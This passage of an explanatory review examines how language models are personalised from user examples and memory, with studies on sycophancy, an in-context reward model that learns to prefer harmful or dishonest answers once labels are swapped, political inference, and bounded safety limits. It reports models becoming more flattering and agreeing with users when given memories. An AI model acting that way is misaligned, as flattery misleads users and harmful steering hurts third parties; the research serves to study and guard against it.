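As a further control, the system should sometimes write for Ines using another user's evidence. This changes only whose preferences the system learned. The FSPO researchers had prepared answers in advance for every possible set of choices, so they could easily have shown each participant an answer meant for someone who had chosen differently. Neither their study nor DITTO's user study included this control.

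Finally, a study needs enough data about each person and enough comparisons overall. Personal weights did not improve rankings in PRISM, but that is weak evidence about someone with hundreds of examples of one kind of task. Many comparisons are needed because the advantage over a good pooled model is likely to be small. If the personalised system's true win rate is 60%, a study needs about 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% level. At 55% it needs about 800, and at 52% about 4,900.

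### The participants who came back

Kirk and colleagues' experiment comes closest to these requirements. The 530 returning participants lived in 52 countries and had given their ratings two years earlier. Each of them compared four models:

- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model after DPO training on everyone's pooled PRISM choices;
- the same model after training that also learned something about each participant;
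- a model whose prompt contained either the participant's demographic details or those details with a summary of their preferences, written by GPT-4o.

The personalised training gives each user a sequence of ten learned vectors, which the system places before the prompt like extra tokens. To learn from limited data, it builds each sequence as a weighted mix of components that all users share. Part of the training loss uses the user's own sequence and the rest uses a generic one, so the model also learns what most people like.

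Participants had four sets of conversations: about anything, about their values, about something controversial, and about their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated them without knowing which was which.

Both fine-tuned models did better than the ordinary one and the one with personal information in its prompt, but the personalised model did only slightly better than the pooled one. With 530 people and four rankings each, the study could probably have detected a true win rate of about 53%, so it is unlikely to have missed a large benefit from personalisation. Nearly all of the improvement came from learning what PRISM's participants liked as a group, much as removing the padding helped everyone at Ines's company.

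This is the best evidence so far about real users, and it is discouraging for anyone hoping to personalise a model from a few dozen ratings on scattered topics. It is less informative about Ines, who writes the same kinds of email every week and can supply finished examples. The ratings were also for very short answers and were two years old, so the participants' tastes may have changed.

Participants said they would rather have a system ask for their judgements or preferences than infer them from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles. That favours methods in which Ines picks the examples herself.

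Fine-tuning also had side effects. It made the models wordier, more sycophantic (prone to agreeing with and flattering the user) and more likely to try to build a relationship with them. Kirk and colleagues found that people reward these traits in short evaluations, and the researchers worry about the long-term consequences. Their experiment took participants 52 minutes on average, so it could not show whether people would still want such a model after using it for months.

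## What should a user's examples not be able to change?

A system that can infer any preference from a user's examples can also infer harmful ones. Suppose Marc, a colleague of Ines's, gives it six payment reminders that all threaten a lawsuit nobody intends to bring. A method that learns only from examples would treat the threat as part of his style, like his short sentences, and would probably repeat it in the next reminder it wrote for him.

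Hong and colleagues tested a more extreme case with ICRM, their reward model that reads preference pairs before scoring new answers. They swapped the labels so that the more harmful or dishonest answer in each pair was marked as preferred. As they added more of these pairs to the prompt, ICRM matched the swapped labels on new pairs more often, with up to 89% accuracy. They count this as steerability because a reward model whose standards are fixed after training can't adapt to reversed ones.

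Few people will try to teach a model to be harmful, but a model can also learn the wrong things from someone who only wants better emails.

### Agreeing with the user

A user's history shows her beliefs as well as her writing style, and a model that sees it may start telling her that she is right. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured this by collecting two weeks of conversations between a chatbot and 38 students at US colleges. They asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without information from a participant's conversations. Another language model judged whether the advice suggested that the person asking had done anything wrong.

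Adding a memory profile, which condenses a user's conversations into the main facts about her, raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Putting the conversations themselves in the prompt raised Llama's agreement by 25% but still made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

Some of the increase in agreement may have little to do with the user. Synthetic conversations, which came from none of the participants, raised agreement by 9% for Gemini and 15% for Llama. The study also measured agreement, not errors, and agreeing is sometimes correct because the person asking for advice has done nothing wrong.

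Jain and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well explanations of political topics reflected their own views. When a model had correctly inferred someone's politics, the ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when it couldn't infer them. Such an explanation could still be entirely true, because a model can reflect someone's politics just by choosing what to stress.

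*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests harder cases, using 200 scenarios that each combine a list of memories about a user with a question whose answer shouldn't depend on her beliefs. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8%, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the time. An algorithm had searched for scenarios that made models fail, and a scenario counted as failed if just one of three answers was bad, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. But failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the memories do make models more sycophantic.

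### Personal details in the wrong place

Another 200 *PersistBench* scenarios test whether a model brings up facts from one part of a user's life when she asks about something unrelated. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. A common failure was applying the user's attributes to somebody else. If Ines asked for help writing a reference for a colleague, the model might attribute Ines's habits to the colleague.

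The one-in-three rule makes these failures look more frequent than they are. If a model had an independent 22% chance of giving a bad answer each time, it would fail about 53% of the scenarios (1 − 0.78³). If it instead gave only bad answers in 53% of the scenarios and none in the rest, 53% of its answers would be bad. A typical model's true rate of bad answers is probably between 22% and 53% on these questions, which were chosen to be difficult.

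In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) compared ways of giving a model a memory. On questions that had nothing to do with the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without any memory, 77.6 with a simple system that retrieves passages from old conversations, and 38.0 with MemU, which summarises them. Over the whole benchmark, which also covers sycophancy and repetitive answers, adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Some loss is expected, because a model without a memory can't misuse one. The differences between memory systems are more informative, and the more elaborate systems generally did worse.

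Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems returned memories even when none were relevant. The models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention (the weight a model puts on a part of its input) as each token of the user's question.

A system can pass on only the memories that resemble the question, but it is hard to do this without losing useful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, the failure rate for irrelevant details fell from 50% to 0%, and the rate for sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the system had almost stopped personalising. When a language model selected the memories instead, failures to use a helpful memory rose only from 19% to 27%. The failure rate for irrelevant details fell from 50% to 31%, and the rate for sycophancy was nearly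 unchanged.

Liu and colleagues' results with profile searches also suggested that similarity is a poor guide to relevance. For example, a note about a supplier's illness might closely match Ines's request for a reminder to that supplier but still not belong in the email.

### Inferring what the user never said

Ordinary text can also reveal things its author would rather keep private. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from what they had written about other subjects. They measured its accuracy with F1, on which random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org, where users had stated their party, and 0.799 on Reddit.

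The score from a single Reddit text was much lower, at 0.606. The higher score came from combining the model's most confident guesses. To see why combining helps, suppose a model guesses correctly from 60% of texts and its errors are independent. A majority vote over five texts would be right 68% of the time, and one over 21 texts 83% of the time. A year of someone's emails may therefore reveal a good deal about them, even if a single email would reveal almost nothing.

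The Reddit result probably overstates the risk for most people. Lee and colleagues chose users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and people with weaker political views should be harder to classify. How much posts reveal also depends on their topic. On Debate.org, posts about religion gave a score of 0.742 and posts about health 0.687, but posts about sport, music or fashion were less revealing. Ines's invoice reminders presumably reveal even less, though her conversations with an assistant may reveal more.

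A system can therefore adapt to someone's politics without asking about them. If the developer uses a list of named attributes, anyone can check whether politics is on it. That is much harder with a latent user variable, because its numbers have no names. If Republicans and Democrats tend to choose different answers, those numbers could separate the two groups without the developer or the user noticing.

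### What someone picks and what she would endorse

Suppose a supplier sends Ines a rude email at the end of a long day, and she picks the harshest of four draft replies. The next morning she is relieved that she never sent it. Her choice was good evidence of what she wanted that evening, but not of how she wants the model to write.

The methods covered so far would count the choice as a preference or dismiss it as a mistake. But she might choose the same way whenever she is angry, so the mistake isn't random. Collecting more choices on bad evenings would only make the system more confident that she likes harsh replies.

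Gârbacea is concerned about systems that keep satisfying such preferences. People change their minds through experience and through ideas they didn't ask for, and a model that always fits their present tastes may remove the occasions for doing so, which she calls value lock-in. The system could also shift what a user wants towards something that benefits the company and then present the result as the user's own preference.

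She suggests that systems should also learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about which of one's preferences to satisfy. For example, many people enjoy reading opinions they share but don't want to see only those. A system could then maximise a user's satisfaction while always showing them a minimum range of views. The proposal is not backed by an experiment.

For Ines, the system could ask once a week which of her recent choices it should learn from, and give those answers more weight than the original clicks. The evidence of what she would endorse should come from her, because a developer who overrides people's choices in the name of their better judgement may be imposing his or her own, and some people do prefer cutting replies after thinking it over.

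### Limits on what can vary

Gârbacea's general answer to these risks is "bounded personalization", in which style and emphasis adapt to the user but the commitments to accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. One way to build it would be to split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y, u) = r_all(x, y) + r_own(x, y, u)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and u the user. Marc's examples can change only the second part.

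Adding the two parts still lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. Suppose Marc's own part ranges from −1 for a style he hates to 1 for a style he loves, and the common part subtracts 1.5 for a false threat. A bluffing reminder in his favourite style scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the −1 for an honest reminder in a style he hates. An honest reminder is certain to score higher than a bluffing one only if the penalty is larger than 2, the full range of Marc's part. Alternatively, the system could discard every draft that contains a false claim and use Marc's preferences only to rank the rest.

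Factual accuracy needs separate scoring even when the user wants the truth. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes factual errors that occur because information about the user becomes entangled with facts inside the model, pulling answers towards the user's history. For instance, if all of Ines's old reminders say that payment is due within 30 days but a new contract allows only 14, a draft that closely imitates the reminders could give the wrong deadline. The paper reports that its correction method, FPPS, consistently restored accuracy without harming personalisation.

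A separate checker could also catch the error by comparing the draft with the contract, without seeing Ines's old emails. It would be less useful if the draft contained no false statements but left out an inconvenient fact. The political explanations that Jain and colleagues studied are difficult for the same reason, since Gârbacea would allow emphasis to vary.

### Learning a limit from many people

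Someone has to decide what goes into the common part of the reward, unless a system can learn that too. Like Shah and colleagues, Lin and Brown (2026) assume in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that people with different goals obey the same constraints, but they learn the constraints from preference pairs instead of demonstrations.

In their model, each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty, K, for anything unsafe. If someone compares two courses of action with L steps each, no user will ever prefer an unsafe one as long as

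K > 2L × (the largest personal reward or cost of a single step)

Marc's reminders had to meet this condition with one step and a largest value of 1. Lin and Brown prove that when this condition holds, a pooled reward model with unlimited data would also rank every safe course of action above every unsafe one. But the pooled model learns the majority's personal tastes along with the shared rule. When most of the data came from people with one goal, the model gave too much reward to behaviour that suited that goal.

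Their method tries to keep the rule and drop the majority's taste:

1. An encoder reads each person's choices and infers a latent user variable, as in variational preference learning.
2. The system learns one way of behaving for each value of that variable. Everyone in the data avoids unsafe actions, so all of these behaviours should avoid them too.
3. For a new task, a second network chooses among the learned behaviours. It tries to maximise a reward that doesn't mention safety, and a penalty keeps it from choosing values unlike those in the data.

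Lin and Brown tested this on six simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run without exceeding a speed limit. They set the average safety cost of a system that pursued only the task to 1.00. Two versions of their method had safety costs of 0.02 and 0.03. These versions had task scores of 0.92 and 0.93, where 1 is the score of a method that was told the true safety rule.

The only language test was a toy problem in which the system chose between ready-made answers to one question. Pursuing the task alone gave a safety cost of 0.24 and a task reward of 0.95. The method lowered the safety cost to 0.00, but it also lowered the task reward to 0.75.

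If this worked for email, Marc's reminders could affect which of the learned behaviours the model used, but they couldn't add bluffing about lawsuits, provided earlier users had avoided it. The method assumes that everyone shares the rule, and it became less safe when the researchers flipped some of the labels at random.

A preference also isn't necessarily worth protecting just because everyone shares it. Kirk and colleagues found that people reward flattery in short conversations. If nearly everyone in the data did so, a method that looks for shared preferences could make flattery part of the fixed behaviour.

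### Profiles that the user can correct

Users can enforce some limits themselves if the system shows them what it has inferred. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that shows people what it infers from their ChatGPT history. It extracts facts from the messages, draws conclusions from those facts, and links each conclusion to the messages behind it. In their example, a user asks for help with a note requesting sick leave, and the tool infers a possible ongoing health problem and pressure at work.

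Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 such inferences about themselves. They were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some wanted wrong or misleading inferences corrected or removed. Others accepted an inference as accurate but wanted to limit who could use it. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps having the information than with the company that runs the chatbot having it. People who agree to share their chat history for a study may be more relaxed about this than most.

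Gârbacea would let people view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and give their explicit settings priority over anything it inferred. But deleting an inference may not be enough. If Ines deletes an inferred note about her health but the system keeps the messages it came from, the system can infer the same thing again. To prevent that, it would have to delete the messages too, or store an instruction not to make that inference.

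These controls mainly protect the user. They don't protect the supplier who receives Marc's false threat, because Marc could see "threatens legal action" in his profile and choose to keep it.

### Who sets the limits

Gârbacea argues for personal preferences on the grounds that training one model on pooled preferences also imposes something on people. Pooled training serves a user less well when they are in the minority on several qualities at once. If 60% of people side with the majority on each of three unrelated qualities, such as formality, detail and directness, only 0.6³, or about 22%, side with it on all three. She also cites a study in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions, which would suggest that a single model for everyone can narrow opinion too.

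One objection is that personalisation makes shared standards impossible to check, because an auditor would face as many models as there are users. Gârbacea replies that fixed bounds solve this, since an auditor can test whether they hold for all users without checking each user's taste in prose. Another objection is that a model with a detailed profile of someone is better equipped to manipulate them. Gârbacea replies that forcing the majority's preferences on everyone is also a kind of manipulation. This is less convincing because, although both may be bad, only a model with a personal profile can exploit a particular person's fears.

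Fixed bounds also bring back the problem that personalisation was meant to solve, because they make one decision for people who disagree. Gârbacea argues that no way of combining different people's preferences is neutral. She would set the bounds through open deliberation and procedures that let people challenge the result, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. Her test is whether a behaviour affects others, so style, tone and format can vary, sensitive topics need safeguards, and accuracy and harm to third parties stay outside the user's control. This is sensible for an assistant that talks only to its user, but Ines's emails go to other people, so even their tone affects someone who didn't choose it.

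For now, the companies that build the models decide what a user's examples can't change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a published set of rules for how its models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the model should follow the safety rule if someone asks for help making a bomb, but should generally comply if someone asks to be roasted, despite a default against abuse.

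Both of these cases involve a direct request, which shows what a user wants more clearly than examples do. Someone who asks for a roast knows what they are asking for. Marc hasn't asked to be insulted if a system only infers from his sarcastic emails that he would enjoy it. A cautious system would let his examples settle matters such as length and greetings, but wait for him to ask before dropping a default that protects him.
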